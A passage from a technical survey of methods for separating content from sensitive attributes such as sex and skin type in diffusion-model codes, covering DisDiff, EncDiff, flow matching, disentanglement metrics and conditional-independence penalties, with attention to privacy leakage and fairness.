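The sign-flipping code now fails. To restore a woman looking right, the network sometimes gets the code of a woman looking right (+30) and sometimes that of a man looking right (−30), and it can't tell which of them the encoder saw. It can restore the picture reliably only if the code gives the angle in the same way for both sexes. The formal guarantee follows from the data processing inequality, because the encoder sees nothing but Z and G′:

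I(Ẑ; G | Z) ≤ I(G′; G | Z)

The right side is zero if the choice of G′ is independent of G.

This guarantee covers the attribute of the picture to be restored, but not G′, the attribute of the picture the encoder receives. An encoder that also recorded G′ would satisfy the guarantee and still reveal the sex of anyone whose photograph it encoded. Keeping the information penalty should close this gap, since the content would use up the whole information budget. Obtaining the pairs is harder. Software can easily recolour a background, but changing only the sex in a portrait is the problem these methods are meant to solve. If the available editor also lengthens the hair, an encoder trained on its pairs will learn to leave hair length out of the content.

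### When the score splits in two

Content distortion cannot occur if content and attribute occupy perpendicular parts of the data. Wang and colleagues analyse this case as the latent subspace model:

x = A_Z z + A_G g

The columns of A_Z and A_G are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and together they span the whole space. Adding noise in the usual way and projecting the result onto each part gives

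zₜ = A_Zᵀxₜ = √αₜ · z + √(1 − αₜ) · A_Zᵀε
gₜ = A_Gᵀxₜ = √αₜ · g + √(1 − αₜ) · A_Gᵀε

The two noise terms are independent for the same reason that a and b were: rotating Gaussian noise leaves its components independent. If z and g are independent too, then so are zₜ and gₜ. Their densities multiply, and the logarithms add:

log pₜ(xₜ) = log p(zₜ) + log p(gₜ)

Taking the gradient with the chain rule splits the score:

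∇ log pₜ(xₜ) = A_Z ∇ log p(zₜ) + A_G ∇ log p(gₜ)

One network can therefore learn the content term and another the attribute term. Wang and colleagues add a loss that makes the attribute network account for as much of the score as possible, and prove that training then finds the correct subspaces, at least for infinitely wide two-layer networks. A linear code perpendicular to the attribute's subspace contains no information about g, even given z.

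For n training examples of d numbers each, their bound on the squared error of the subspaces is proportional to √(d⁵ log³ n / n). A 32 × 32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 numbers, so d⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁷. Ignoring constants, the bound becomes informative only with more images than anyone could collect.

Training worked with far fewer examples on synthetic data, where 4,000 examples of ten numbers each were enough for the method to recover the content subspace almost exactly once the added loss had enough weight. For real images, Wang and colleagues used a related loss, the denoising error with the code blanked out, which makes the network rely on the label wherever it can. In one test, the content was the shape of a handwritten digit and the attribute was the background colour. The model copied the grey input when trained without the added loss but applied the requested colour when trained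 with it, and structural similarity to the correct image rose from 0.42 to 0.66. In a second test, the model had to remove a random colour shift from small photographs. Similarity rose only from 0.05 to 0.07, so the restored images still had little in common with the originals.

The speech results are mixed. An existing diffusion model converted recordings into the voices of a few known speakers to make differences between speakers matter less to a classifier. Emotion recognition accuracy rose from 71.5% to 97.2%. For the severity of ALS, a disease of the nerves that control movement, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 54.9 to 51.2 at best, and for detecting Alzheimer's disease it hardly changed (from 70.6 to 70.8 at best). Wang and colleagues suspect that the model was trained on too little speech from ill people. They didn't train it with their own loss, and they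 measured how useful the converted speech was but not how much it revealed about the original speaker.

### What independence would discard

For sensitive attributes, the weakest assumption is that content and attribute are independent. Many diseases become more common with age, and many occupations employ mostly men or mostly women. The score then has a third term, which doesn't belong to either part:

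∇ log [ p(zₜ, gₜ) / (p(zₜ) · p(gₜ)) ]

In the earlier linear denoiser for hair and faces, this term is what gives the face its weight in the estimate of the hair.

The information budget changes as well. Repeating the calculation without assuming independence gives

I(Ẑ; G) = I(Ẑ; X) − I(Z; X) + I(Z; G)

Suppose that half of the patients are over 65, that 20% of the older patients and 5% of the younger ones have a disease, and that the disease is the only content. The diagnosis carries 0.54 bits of information and reveals 0.04 bits about the age group. A budget of 0.54 bits, enough to store the diagnosis, permits up to 0.04 bits of leakage about age. Forcing independence from age requires a budget of 0.50 bits.

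A code of that size exists, but it no longer contains the diagnosis. The encoder could give each patient a random number from 0 to 100, drawing it from the range that fits the patient's age and health:

| Number | Patient over 65 | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Ill | Ill |
| 5 to 20 | Ill | Healthy |
| 20 to 100 | Healthy | Healthy |

All numbers are equally likely in both age groups, so age can't be inferred from the number. The number and the age together determine the diagnosis. A 12 means illness at 70 but health at 40, so if someone changes an ill patient's age label from 70 to 40 and keeps the 12, the decoder will draw a healthy patient. The correlation has distorted the content, and here a better encoder can't prevent it.

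The loss has a lower limit. As in the earlier example of men and women, a diagnostic rule that uses only an independent code must flag the same share of both groups. Because the groups are equally large and their disease rates differ by 15 points, the rule misdiagnoses at least 7.5% of all patients. Declaring everyone healthy would misdiagnose 12.5%, while a rule using a code that stored the diagnosis could avoid all errors.

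Occupation raises the same problem. In portraits that match the US workforce, almost all electricians are men, so a content code fully independent of gender could not record "electrician". Balancing gender across occupations restores independence, but of the three sources of entanglement, it cleanly fixes only correlations introduced by data collection.

Conditional independence, I(Ẑ; G | Z) = 0, is a better aim when the dependence is real, because it lets the code store the diagnosis or the occupation. When content and attribute are associated, a code that keeps all the content cannot meet both conditions. He and colleagues proved a similar result for linear erasure. Augmented pairs suit the conditional aim because the inequality behind them doesn't require Z and G to be independent, but they still need data containing every combination of content and attribute. If no man in the training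 data smiles, training doesn't determine what the network should draw when given the code for a smile and the label "man".

### Factors that change the image in perpendicular directions

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, do without both labels and independence. They argue that hair length and gender are distinct concepts even though they are correlated, because each changes the image in its own way. Their first assumption makes this precise. If f turns the factors z into an image, then small changes in two different factors must move the image in perpendicular directions:

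(∂f/∂zᵢ)ᵀ (∂f/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j

This assumption can sometimes distinguish s and c from their rotated versions a and b. Suppose an image consists of two measurements, 3s and c. A small change in s moves the image along (3, 0), and a small change in c moves it along (0, 1). These directions are perpendicular. A change in a moves the image along (2.12, 0.71), and a change in b moves it along (−2.12, 0.71). Their inner product is −4, so they are not perpendicular, and the assumption excludes a and b. If the measurements were s and c instead, the inner product would be zero for both pairs, and the assumption could not distinguish them.

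The second assumption covers this case. It requires each factor to have a bounded range and to be able to take any value in that range, whatever values the other factors take. If s and c both run from −1 to 1, their possible combinations fill a square. In terms of the rotated factors a and b, the same combinations fill a diamond. When a is at its maximum, b can only be 0, so a and b violate the assumption. Factors that satisfy it can still be strongly correlated, with some combinations much rarer than others, as long as every combination is possible.

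Simon and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions and some technical ones, the data determine the factors except for their order and the scale of each. The technical assumptions are that f is invertible and very smooth, and that changing several factors together doesn't produce a kind of effect that is absent when they change one at a time. This result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge. Locatello and colleagues proved that some restriction is necessary, and perpendicular effects are one such restriction.

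In tests with three, six or nine synthetic factors, Simon and colleagues trained 720 normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn simple noise into data. Ordinary flows fitted the data but did not recover the factors. Flows with a penalty for effects that were not perpendicular often came close to recovering them and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. The experiments did not include diffusion models. Enforcing the condition efficiently on data as large as photographs remains an open problem.

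Sensitive attributes only partly meet these assumptions. The theory requires factors that can change by small amounts, so it applies to how feminine a face looks but not to a label with two values. Rare combinations, such as long-haired men in many collections, are enough in principle, but a collection with no bearded women violates the slider assumption. The effects of different attributes may also overlap. If looking more masculine and being heavier both make a face wider, sex and weight move some of the same pixels in the same direction. A method that requires perpendicular effects would then find two other factors, each a mixture of sex and weight.

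Even perfect separation would not hide the attribute. If a data holder deleted the factor for sex, a recipient could still infer sex from correlated factors such as hair length.

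## Learning separate factors without attribute labels

Many data holders have no labels for sex, age or race, sometimes because privacy rules prevent them from recording any. Several groups have therefore trained diffusion models to find separate factors without labels. Unlabelled images alone cannot determine the factors, so each method needs a further assumption, which its designers build into an extra loss, the network or the choice of data.

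### A separate correction for each code

Yang and colleagues built DisDiff on top of a finished diffusion model, which stays fixed. An encoder turns the clean image x₀ into N codes z¹, …, zᴺ of 32 numbers each. A second network G takes the noisy image xₜ and one of the codes and estimates ∇ log p(zᶜ | xₜ), the change to the noisy image that would make it fit this code better. Classifier guidance uses the same kind of term, but there a person has decided what the classifier looks for. Here nobody has decided what zᶜ stands for. For any set S of codes, the corrected noise prediction is

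ε̂_S(xₜ, t) = ε̂(xₜ, t) − √(1 − αₜ) · Σ G(xₜ, zᶜ, t)

where the sum runs over the codes c in S. With all N codes, the model should reconstruct the image, so the first loss is the ordinary noise-prediction error of this corrected prediction, apart from a scaling factor that depends on the step. With only one code, the model generates pictures that share one property with the original, such as the colour of a wall, and differ in the rest.

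Adding these is valid only if the codes are independent given the noisy image, as with the separate corrections for digit and colour. Yang and colleagues point out that the codes are independent given the clean image, because the encoder computes every code from it. That condition is weaker, so the sum is only an approximation for correlated properties such as sex and hair length.

Reconstruction alone would allow two codes to share hair and sex between them in any mixture. DisDiff therefore adds two losses. Training picks one code c at random and makes two quick predictions of the clean image, one without any code and one with code c only. The encoder turns these predictions back into codes, ẑᵏ for the first and z̃ᵏ for the second. The invariant loss compares them:

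L_in = −log [ exp(d_c) / Σₖ exp(dₖ) ],  dₖ = ‖z̃ᵏ − ẑᵏ‖

The loss is low if using a code changes that code much more than any other. Suppose there are three codes, for hair, sex and background, and using the hair code changes the hair code by 2 and the background code by 0.1. The loss is 0.56 if the sex code changes by 1.5, and 0.26 if it changes by only 0.1.

The variant loss has the same form but replaces dₖ with ‖ẑᵏ − zᵏ‖ − ‖z̃ᵏ − zᵏ‖, which measures how much closer the correction has moved the picture's code k to that of the original image. This difference should be largest for code c. Both losses have more weight at steps where the code makes a large difference to the predicted image.

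The method can fail to separate sensitive attributes because it uses its own encoder to check whether anything else has changed. If one code describes both long hair and a feminine face, using it changes only that code, so both losses can be low. The losses penalise interference between codes but don't penalise a single code for mixing two properties.

### Two scores for separation

Researchers usually test these methods on pictures whose factors they know exactly. Shapes3D has 480,000 pictures of an object in a room, with six factors: the colours of the floor, wall and object, and the object's size, shape and orientation. Cars3D has about 18,000 pictures of cars, with three labelled factors. MPI3D has about a million pictures of an object in a controlled setting, with seven factors, including the height of the camera.

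To compute the FactorVAE score, the tester collects pictures that share the value of one factor and vary in all others. The tester then finds the component of the code that varies least, relative to its usual variation, and uses it to guess which factor the pictures share. The score is the share of correct guesses.

The DCI disentanglement score (DCI from here on) measures whether each component is useful for only one factor. Decision trees learn to predict the factors from the code, and Pᵢⱼ is the share of component i's usefulness that goes to factor j. With K factors, the component's score is

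Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ · log_K Pᵢⱼ

The overall score averages the component scores, giving more weight to more useful components. On Shapes3D, a component scores 1 if it helps predict only one factor, 0.61 if it is equally useful for two factors, and 0 if it is equally useful for all six.

DisDiff reached a FactorVAE score of 0.902 and a DCI of 0.723 on Shapes3D. DCI fell to 0.620 without the variant loss, 0.538 without the invariant loss, and 0.414 without either. Both of these extra losses train only G. When Yang and colleagues also used them to train the encoder, DCI fell to 0.026, perhaps because the encoder no longer learned to support reconstruction.

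### Codes that work like the words of a prompt

Yang, Lan and colleagues (2024) introduce EncDiff in *Diffusion Model with Cross Attention as an Inductive Bias for Disentanglement*. They train an encoder and a latent diffusion model together, with no loss beyond the usual noise-prediction error. The encoder reduces each image to 20 numbers. A separate small network turns each number into a vector, and the U-Net receives these vectors through cross-attention, as if they were words in a prompt. Each location in the image can then draw on different vectors. In the trained model, attention to one vector covers the wall and attention to another covers the floor.

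On Shapes3D, EncDiff had a DCI of 0.969. To find out why, Yang, Lan and colleagues changed one part at a time:

| Version | FactorVAE score | DCI |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| 32 numbers per code from the start | 0.999 | 0.900 |
| Codes rescale the feature maps, as in a diffusion autoencoder | 0.911 | 0.637 |
| Ordinary decoder instead of a diffusion model | 0.537 | 0.178 |

They attribute diffusion's importance to its noise levels. The more noise an image has, the less information it carries, so training puts the codes under a range of information limits. The explanation is plausible, but the exact range seems to matter little, since four different noise schedules all gave a DCI between 0.924 and 0.969.

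Cross-attention made DisDiff worse, lowering its DCI from 0.723 to 0.591. DisDiff's second network receives one code at a time. With a single code, the attention weight is 1 at every location, so attention cannot assign different regions to different codes.

Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, make this division into regions explicit. They keep EncDiff's encoder and cross-attention but train a flow model. On a straight path from noise n to the image's latent x, the network predicts the velocity v = x − n. A further attention step divides the velocity at each location among the codes, with shares aᵢ that add up to 1, so code i accounts for vᵢ = aᵢ · v. An extra loss then averages the squared cosine similarity over all pairs of codes:

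L_orth = mean over i ≠ j of [ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ / (‖vᵢ‖ · ‖vⱼ‖) ]²

Since the shares cannot be negative, this loss approaches zero only if different codes account for different places in the picture. Suppose a picture has two locations with equal velocity. If two codes have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 at one location and 0.2 and 0.8 at the other, their squared similarity is 0.22. If they have equal shares at both locations, it is 1. On MPI3D, the loss raised DCI from 0.637 to 0.710. The assumption that different factors affect different places suits walls and floors better than sex or age, which affect the whole face, as other properties also affect every part of it.

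Chi and colleagues also found that DCI does not penalise a model for encoding the same factor in several components. When they increased the number of codes on MPI3D from 10 to 30, DCI rose from 0.649 to 0.757, but completeness, which measures how far each factor is concentrated in one component, fell from 0.609 to 0.573. Two components that both encode only wall colour would each receive the maximum DCI score. This matters when deleting an attribute, because if two components both encoded sex, deleting one would leave the attribute in the other.

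*Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (Jung, Lee and Hong, 2025) mixes the codes of two images, taking each code at random from one or the other, and decodes the mixture. Training requires the decoded image to be probable under a separate diffusion model and to yield the same mixture of codes when encoded again. In an ablation on Shapes3D, the reconstruction loss alone gave a DCI of 0.175, and both requirements together raised it to 0.887.

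This method assumes that every combination of factor values makes a realistic picture. If the training images include almost no bearded women, the separate diffusion model would assign a low probability to a bearded woman's face. Training may then favour a code that stores sex and beard together, because swapping them together always gives a probable face.

Jung and colleagues can change the assumption by using a different mixing rule. For scenes that combine a painting style with several objects, they kept one code for the style and let the objects move freely between the other codes. Swapping the style code produced the right style in 96.5% of pictures, compared with 0.9% for DisDiff, whose losses assume a fixed list of factors.

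### Equally good pictures, different codes

Two training runs can reconstruct images equally well and still learn very different codes. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained a small diffusion autoencoder with cross-attention on Shapes3D 25 times, using a different random seed each time. They tracked reconstruction and separation throughout training and found two patterns, which they call regimes. In the disentanglement regime, both improved gradually. In the reconstruction regime, the model was close to its best reconstruction after about a fifth of the training, but its codes were much less separated and remained so at the end.

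The U-Net's skip connections may be why the factors stay entangled, because they let the network restore an image without organised codes. When Rasal and colleagues removed the connections, separation improved but reconstruction became much worse. Their method, SteeringDRL, keeps a version of the connections but multiplies each by a learned weight that starts near zero. It also begins training on images in which the noise is no stronger than the picture, then adds heavier and lighter noise levels over the first 32,000 training steps.

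In a larger model with ten codes, SteeringDRL raised the average DCI on Shapes3D from 0.828 to 0.926 and reduced the standard deviation across seeds from 0.099 to 0.043. Changing only the weight that the loss gives to each noise level raised the average about as much, to 0.932, but the standard deviation fell only to 0.077. The main benefit of the full method is therefore more consistent results.

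The role of noise is also less clear than that of the skip connections. Training the small model only on heavy noise gave fairly good separation early on, but starting with heavy noise pushed runs of the larger model toward the reconstruction regime.

The table gives the FactorVAE score followed by DCI. The first row is an older variational autoencoder, for which the FactorVAE score was designed. The repeated EncDiff and SteeringDRL runs all use 20 codes, the same network size and the same amount of training, but the other rows differ in these settings.

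| Method | Shapes3D | Cars3D | MPI3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.840 / 0.611 | 0.906 / 0.161 | 0.152 / 0.240 |
| DisDiff | 0.902 / 0.723 | 0.976 / 0.232 | 0.617 / 0.337 |
| Mixing the codes of two images | 0.975 / 0.837 | 0.877 / 0.365 | 0.708 / 0.458 |
| EncDiff, original | 0.999 / 0.969 | 0.773 / 0.279 | 0.872 / 0.685 |
| EncDiff, repeated | 0.995 / 0.916 | 0.765 / 0.258 | 0.899 / 0.670 |
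| SteeringDRL | 1.000 / 0.954 | 1.000 / 0.624 | 0.870 / 0.690 |
| Flow matching | 1.000 / 0.977 | 0.980 / 0.487 | 0.931 / 0.710 |

Shapes3D no longer distinguishes the best methods, because the two EncDiff results on it differ by 0.053 in DCI, more than the gap between the original EncDiff result and flow matching. Cars3D is a doubtful test because its labels leave out factors such as colour, so a method can lose points for finding one of them. MPI3D still shows clear progress since DisDiff, but even the best DCI is well below 1.

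These scores also require labelled factors. Reconstruction quality doesn't show which regime a run has followed, so someone without labels can't reliably pick the run with the best-separated codes.

### Results on real faces

CelebA is a harder test, with attribute labels but no complete list of factors. Researchers use the total AUROC difference (TAD). For each attribute, they find the two components that best predict it on their own and subtract the lower AUROC from the higher. TAD is the sum of these differences.

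A variational autoencoder with a strong limit on the information in its code tends to separate factors better but produces blurred images. *Denoising Multi-β VAE* (Uppal, Takida and colleagues, 2025), included in the comparison below, trains a single autoencoder at many strengths of this limit, then uses a diffusion model to turn a strongly limited code into a detailed one. On Shapes3D, its DCI was only 0.621, about the same as FactorVAE's.

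| Method | TAD | FID |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion autoencoder | 0.155 | 22.7 |
| DisDiff | 0.305 | 18.2 |
| Multi-β VAE with diffusion | 0.378 | 17.9 |
| EncDiff | 0.638 | 14.8 |
| Flow matching | 0.913 | 7.8 |

Separation and image quality improved together, so better separation does not require worse images. But a TAD of 0.913 is far from complete separation. TAD is a sum over attributes, so if ten attributes contributed equally, the best component for each would lead the second best by only 0.09.

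TAD is also a poor measure of how much a code discloses. If the best component for sex has an AUROC of 0.95 and the second best 0.70, sex adds 0.25 to the total. With the best component deleted, the second would still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.70, and a probe that combined several components might do better. The totals also don't show how much each attribute, such as sex or age, contributes.

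Yang and colleagues acknowledge that, without guidance, the factors DisDiff finds in natural images may be hard for people to interpret. A data holder might therefore have 20 separate codes without knowing which contain information about sex.

### Correlated factors and fairness

The rendered scenes don't have the main difficulty with sensitive attributes, which is that they correlate with other factors. Träuble and colleagues point out that the popular benchmarks, including Shapes3D, Cars3D and MPI3D, have perfectly independent factors by design. For example, a red object in Shapes3D is no more likely to be large than a blue one. In CelebA, however, sex and hair are correlated.

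Träuble and colleagues tested the effect of correlation by changing the sampling of three benchmarks so that selected pairs of factors were correlated. They trained 4,260 variational autoencoders, whose components often mixed the correlated factors, as in the earlier example of size and viewing angle. The proof that such autoencoders must mix these factors doesn't cover all the diffusion methods above. However, those methods were scored on independent factors, so their scores don't show that they would separate correlated factors any better.

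A few labels can correct the mixing after training, and pairs of images can prevent some of it during training. The images in each pair differ in only some factors, as neighbouring video frames do. The model estimates which components have stayed the same and replaces their values for both images with a shared average. Nobody has to name the factors, but such pairs, like augmented pairs, are hard to obtain for sensitive attributes.

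Whether separate codes lead to fairer decisions is a further question. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, examined it with 12,600 variational autoencoders trained without labels on seven sets of simple images. They treated one factor as the target y and another as the sensitive attribute s, and repeated this for every pair. A classifier learned to predict the target from the code with 10,000 labelled examples. They measured

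unfairness = average over s of TV[ p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s) ]

Here ŷ is the prediction, and TV is the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For a yes-or-no prediction, TV is the difference in the share of positive answers.

The target and the sensitive attribute were independent, so a classifier without errors would have had an unfairness of zero. Yet unfairness reached 15% to 25% in five of the seven datasets. To see how this can happen, suppose that 40% of women and 40% of men have a disease, and that scans show it clearly in women but not at all in men. A classifier that always chooses the more likely answer flags 40% of the women and none of the men. If there are equal numbers of women and men, it flags 20% of people overall, and the unfairness is 20%.

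Codes with a higher DCI tended to give fairer predictions, and the link was stronger for DCI than for the other scores. One explanation is that a classifier can more easily ignore a sensitive attribute that has its own component. But more accurate predictions were also fairer, so accuracy may explain part of the link. In the medical example, separation would not help, because the men's scans don't contain the missing information.

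Locatello and colleagues left cases where the target correlates with the sensitive attribute for later work. In those cases, even perfect separation would not give equal predictions across groups. If a disease is twice as common in women, a classifier that uses only a perfect code for the disease will flag women twice as often as men.

Chi and colleagues tested how many labels a classifier needs when it is trained on codes from newer diffusion and flow models, but they measured accuracy and not fairness. On Shapes3D, a classifier trained on flow-matching codes with 100 labelled examples kept 89.0% of the accuracy it reached with 10,000, compared with 73.2% for DisDiff's codes. Codes that need few labels are useful to a hospital with few labelled scans, but they might be equally useful to an attacker, because if a classifier can learn to detect disease from 100 examples, it may also be able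 to learn to detect sex from 100.

### Fixed and changing properties in recordings

Unlike single images, video and audio let a method assume that some properties stay the same over time while others change. In a short recording, for example, a person's apparent sex and face shape stay the same while their expression and words change. *DiffSDA* (Zisling, Naiman and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to separate the two kinds of property. It gives each recording one fixed code s and a changing code dᵗ for each moment t. The diffusion model restores each moment from a noisy version of it, together with s and dᵗ.

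The only loss is the denoising error. A single s represents the whole recording, so it cannot encode mouth movements. Each dᵗ could in principle repeat the fixed properties, but it is short, so repeating them would use space needed for the changing properties. The length of dᵗ again sets an information budget. The method doesn't require the fixed and changing properties to be independent. This makes it more realistic than many earlier methods, because some expressions, for example, may be more common among some groups of people.

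Zisling and colleagues tested the separation on speech by trying to identify the speaker from each code. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50%, so the rate should be low for the fixed code, which is meant to identify the speaker, and close to 50% for the changing codes. The table compares DiffSDA with two earlier methods, SPYL and DBSE, that don't use diffusion.

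| Method | TIMIT, fixed | TIMIT, changing | LibriSpeech, fixed | LibriSpeech, changing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPYL | 3.4% | 33.2% | 24.9% | 49.8% |
| DBSE | 3.5% | 34.6% | 16.8% | 22.6% |
| DiffSDA | 4.4% | 46.7% | 11.0% | 45.9% |

On both speech collections, DiffSDA's changing codes revealed little about the speaker's identity in this test. SPYL's changing codes revealed even less on LibriSpeech, but its fixed code also identified speakers much less reliably. The test doesn't directly measure whether the codes reveal sex or age. A code that can't identify individual speakers might still distinguish women's voices from men's, just as some brain-scan codes were hard to link to a person but revealed sex.

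The fixed code still combines many properties. Zisling and colleagues looked for the directions in which the fixed codes of face videos varied most. Moving a code along one direction made the face look more masculine or feminine, and moving it along another changed the skin tone.

If the task concerns speech or movement, a data holder could share only the changing codes and keep the fixed one private. This does not work if the task depends on a fixed property. For example, a chronic disease lasts much longer than a recording, so its signs are likely to end up in the same code as the patient's sex.

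## Training a code to exclude a labelled attribute

A data holder who has labels for sex or race doesn't have to wait for training to put the attribute in a component of its own. Training can estimate how much a code reveals about the label and penalise the encoder for it:

L = L_task + λ · R(z, s)

Here L_task is the ordinary loss, such as the noise-prediction error. R estimates the dependence between the code z and the attribute s, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The true dependence is impractical to compute for a code of 512 numbers, so every method uses a substitute, which can be low even when the code still contains information about the attribute.

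### Adversaries, information bounds and kernels

An adversary is a second network trained alongside the encoder to predict the attribute from the code. The adversary learns to lower its cross-entropy, while the encoder learns to raise it. The encoder is penalized only for information the current adversary can find, and a newly trained attacker may find more, as the TEMPER experiments on face-recognition codes showed. Ramachandranpillai, Sikder and Heintz add in *Fair Latent Deep Generative Models (FLDGMs)* that an adversary can rarely be trained to convergence, which makes the procedure unstable.

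Cross-entropy is also a poor target because it has no upper limit. An adversary that gives both sexes a probability of 50% has a cross-entropy of 0.69, while one that gives the wrong sex a probability of 99% every time has a cross-entropy of 4.6. The encoder's loss is much lower in the second case, even though reversing the adversary's answers identifies everyone's sex. Rewarding uncertain predictions is safer than rewarding wrong ones. *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this by maximising the entropy of the adversary's predictions.

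Other methods minimise an upper bound on the mutual information between the code and the attribute. TraceDiffusion uses one such bound, CLUB, to separate identity from attributes. CLUB is the average log probability of the attribute given the person's own code, minus the average given a random person's code. Suppose that half of the people are women and that the code is a single bit that matches the sex of 90% of them. The mutual information is 0.53 bits and CLUB is 1.27 bits, a loose but valid bound. But if the network that estimates the probabilities outputs 50% for every code, the estimate of CLUB is zero, which is below the mutual information. The encoder can therefore lower the penalty by making the network less accurate, just as it can with an adversary.

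A kernel measure needs no second network. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) compares all pairs among n people:

HSIC = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

K contains the similarity between each pair of codes, L contains the similarity between the same two people's attributes, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high if people with similar codes tend to have the same attribute. With a suitable measure of similarity, such as a Gaussian function of distance, HSIC for the whole population is zero only if code and attribute are independent.

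The result depends heavily on how similarity is measured. If similarity is an ordinary product and the code is a single number, HSIC is the squared covariance, which misses the same nonlinear information as a linear probe. If similarity is a bell curve much narrower than the distances between codes, each person's code is similar only to itself, so K stays close to the identity matrix whatever the encoder does, and the penalty provides no direction for improving the encoder.

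### Hiding skin type in a diffusion autoencoder

In their basic form, these penalties push the code toward full independence from the attribute, which removes some of the information needed for the task when the task label and the attribute are associated. Hwa and colleagues aim only for conditional independence. They trained a diffusion autoencoder whose semantic code should reveal a person's sex (the task label y) but, among people of the same sex, nothing about skin type (the sensitive attribute s).

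Their penalty compares each person's own code z with a resampled code z′, which the method draws at random from people of the same sex in the same training batch. Two discriminators try to tell the two kinds of code apart. D₁ sees the code and the sex label, and D₂ also sees the skin type:

L_D1 = E[log D₁(z, y)] + E[log(1 − D₁(z′, y))]

L_D2 = E[log D₂(z, s, y)] + E[log(1 − D₂(z′, s, y))]

L_CI = (L_D1 − L_D2)²

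The encoder minimises λ · L_CI together with the autoencoder's usual loss and the error in predicting sex.

Among women, own codes and resampled codes have the same distribution, so D₁ does no better than chance, and L_D1 is −1.39. If the code contains no information about skin type, D₂ does no better than chance either, and L_CI is zero. Now suppose there are two equally common skin types and the code reveals which one a person has. Half of the resampled codes then don't match the stated skin type. The best D₂ gives these codes zero probability of being the person's own, and gives the matching codes a probability of two thirds. L_D2 rises to −0.95, and L_CI is 0.19. The penalty shares a weakness with other adversarial methods, because L_CI is also zero when D₂ fails to detect a dependence.

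An earlier method used two discriminators in this way on predicted labels. Resampling from the batch made it possible to use them on codes, whose distribution changes throughout training. Hwa and colleagues first compared constraining the prediction with constraining the code on small synthetic images, each with a relevant and a protected pair of bright spots. They measured the remaining dependence with squared distance correlation, which ranges from 0 (independence) to 1. It was 0.432 without a constraint, 0.298 with a constraint on the prediction and 0.055 with a constraint on the code, so constraining only the prediction left most of the dependence in the network.

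Accuracy on these images fell from 94% to 87% with the constraint on the prediction and to 84% with the constraint on the code. The relevant brightness ran from 1 to 4 in one class and from 3 to 7 in the other, so a classifier that ignores the protected spots can get 87.5% of the images right with a threshold at 4. The constraint on the code therefore also removed a little legitimate accuracy. Hwa and colleagues give a lower figure, 83%, as the ideal for such a classifier.

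### Results on 1,270 faces

For the main experiment, Hwa and colleagues used Gender Shades, a collection of 1,270 photographs of people from three African and three European countries, each labelled with sex and one of six skin types. They started from a diffusion model that others had trained on 70,000 faces. The table compares the constrained code with an ordinary diffusion autoencoder and two earlier methods, neither of which generates images. BR-Net uses an adversary, and the other method minimises mutual information. The opportunity gap is the average difference in true positive rates between skin types.

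| Method | Balanced accuracy for sex | Opportunity gap | Squared distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary diffusion autoencoder | 93.0% | 11.5% | 0.326 |
| Constraint on the semantic code | 96.6% | 5.0% | 0.076 |
| BR-Net | 94.8% | 5.3% | 0.170 |
| Mutual-information penalty | 88.8% | 8.4% | 0.022 |

The mutual-information penalty removed the most dependence, but its accuracy was almost eight points below that of the constrained code. Its opportunity gap was also larger, so removing more information about skin type from a code doesn't necessarily lead to more equal treatment of people with different skin types.

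Surprisingly, removing information improved accuracy. This may be partly because the constrained encoder was trained with sex labels from the start, while the ordinary autoencoder learned its code without them and had a classifier added afterwards. The comparison doesn't include an encoder trained with the labels but without the constraint, so it doesn't separate the two effects. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 97.5% for the lightest skin type but fell from 90.1% to 87.3% for the darkest.

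### The attribute moves into the noise code

The constrained autoencoder produced blurred, unrealistic faces. Hwa and colleagues explain that skin type is associated with many facial features, so the constraint kept much of the face out of the semantic code. The model encoded these features in the noise code instead.

The chain rule for mutual information shows why the information had to go somewhere. Let n be the noise code. If the two codes together restore the photograph, they contain everything it reveals about skin type, and

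I(z, n; s | y) = I(z; s | y) + I(n; s | z, y)

The photographs fix the left side, so when training lowers the first term on the right, the second must rise by the same amount. DDIM inversion produces this increase without further training, because it finds whatever noise map restores the photograph from the given semantic code.

The equation shows that the noise code reveals skin type in combination with the semantic code, but not that it does so by itself. Hwa and colleagues didn't train a probe on the noise code, so the poor images are the only experimental evidence of how much information moved into it. They may be poor because a random noise map lacks the facial features that the decoder now gets from the noise code.

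The 0.076 describes only the semantic code. Anyone who also receives the noise map and the decoder can restore the photograph and see the person's skin type. LEACE leaves an existing noise map unchanged, but here the noise map takes on the information that the semantic code loses, so it reveals more than before. To keep skin type private, the data holder has to withhold the noise map, which means the recipient can't reconstruct the original face.

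Hwa and colleagues solved the problem of image quality by giving the attribute a place of its own. They applied the constraint to only part of the semantic code and trained the rest to predict skin type:

L = λ₁ · L_CI + λ₂ · L_skin + L_task

L_skin is the error in predicting skin type from the reserved part. The images became clear again. Setting the reserved part to the values for each of the six skin types changed the skin gradually while the rest of the face looked much the same.

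A data holder could delete the reserved part before sharing the code, but the experiment doesn't show that this is safe. Hwa and colleagues judged this version only by its pictures and report no measure of dependence for the part they constrained. Their generated women sometimes wear headwraps, which they describe as a permitted effect of sex. But if headwraps are more common among darker-skinned women, a constrained part that records them would reveal skin type among women, which the constraint forbids. In that case, either the headwraps come from the reserved part or the noise, or the constraint didn't fully hold.

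Sharing the noise code is risky here too. A recipient could decode the face six times, setting the reserved part to a different skin type each time, and look for the most natural result.

### A separate place for shared features

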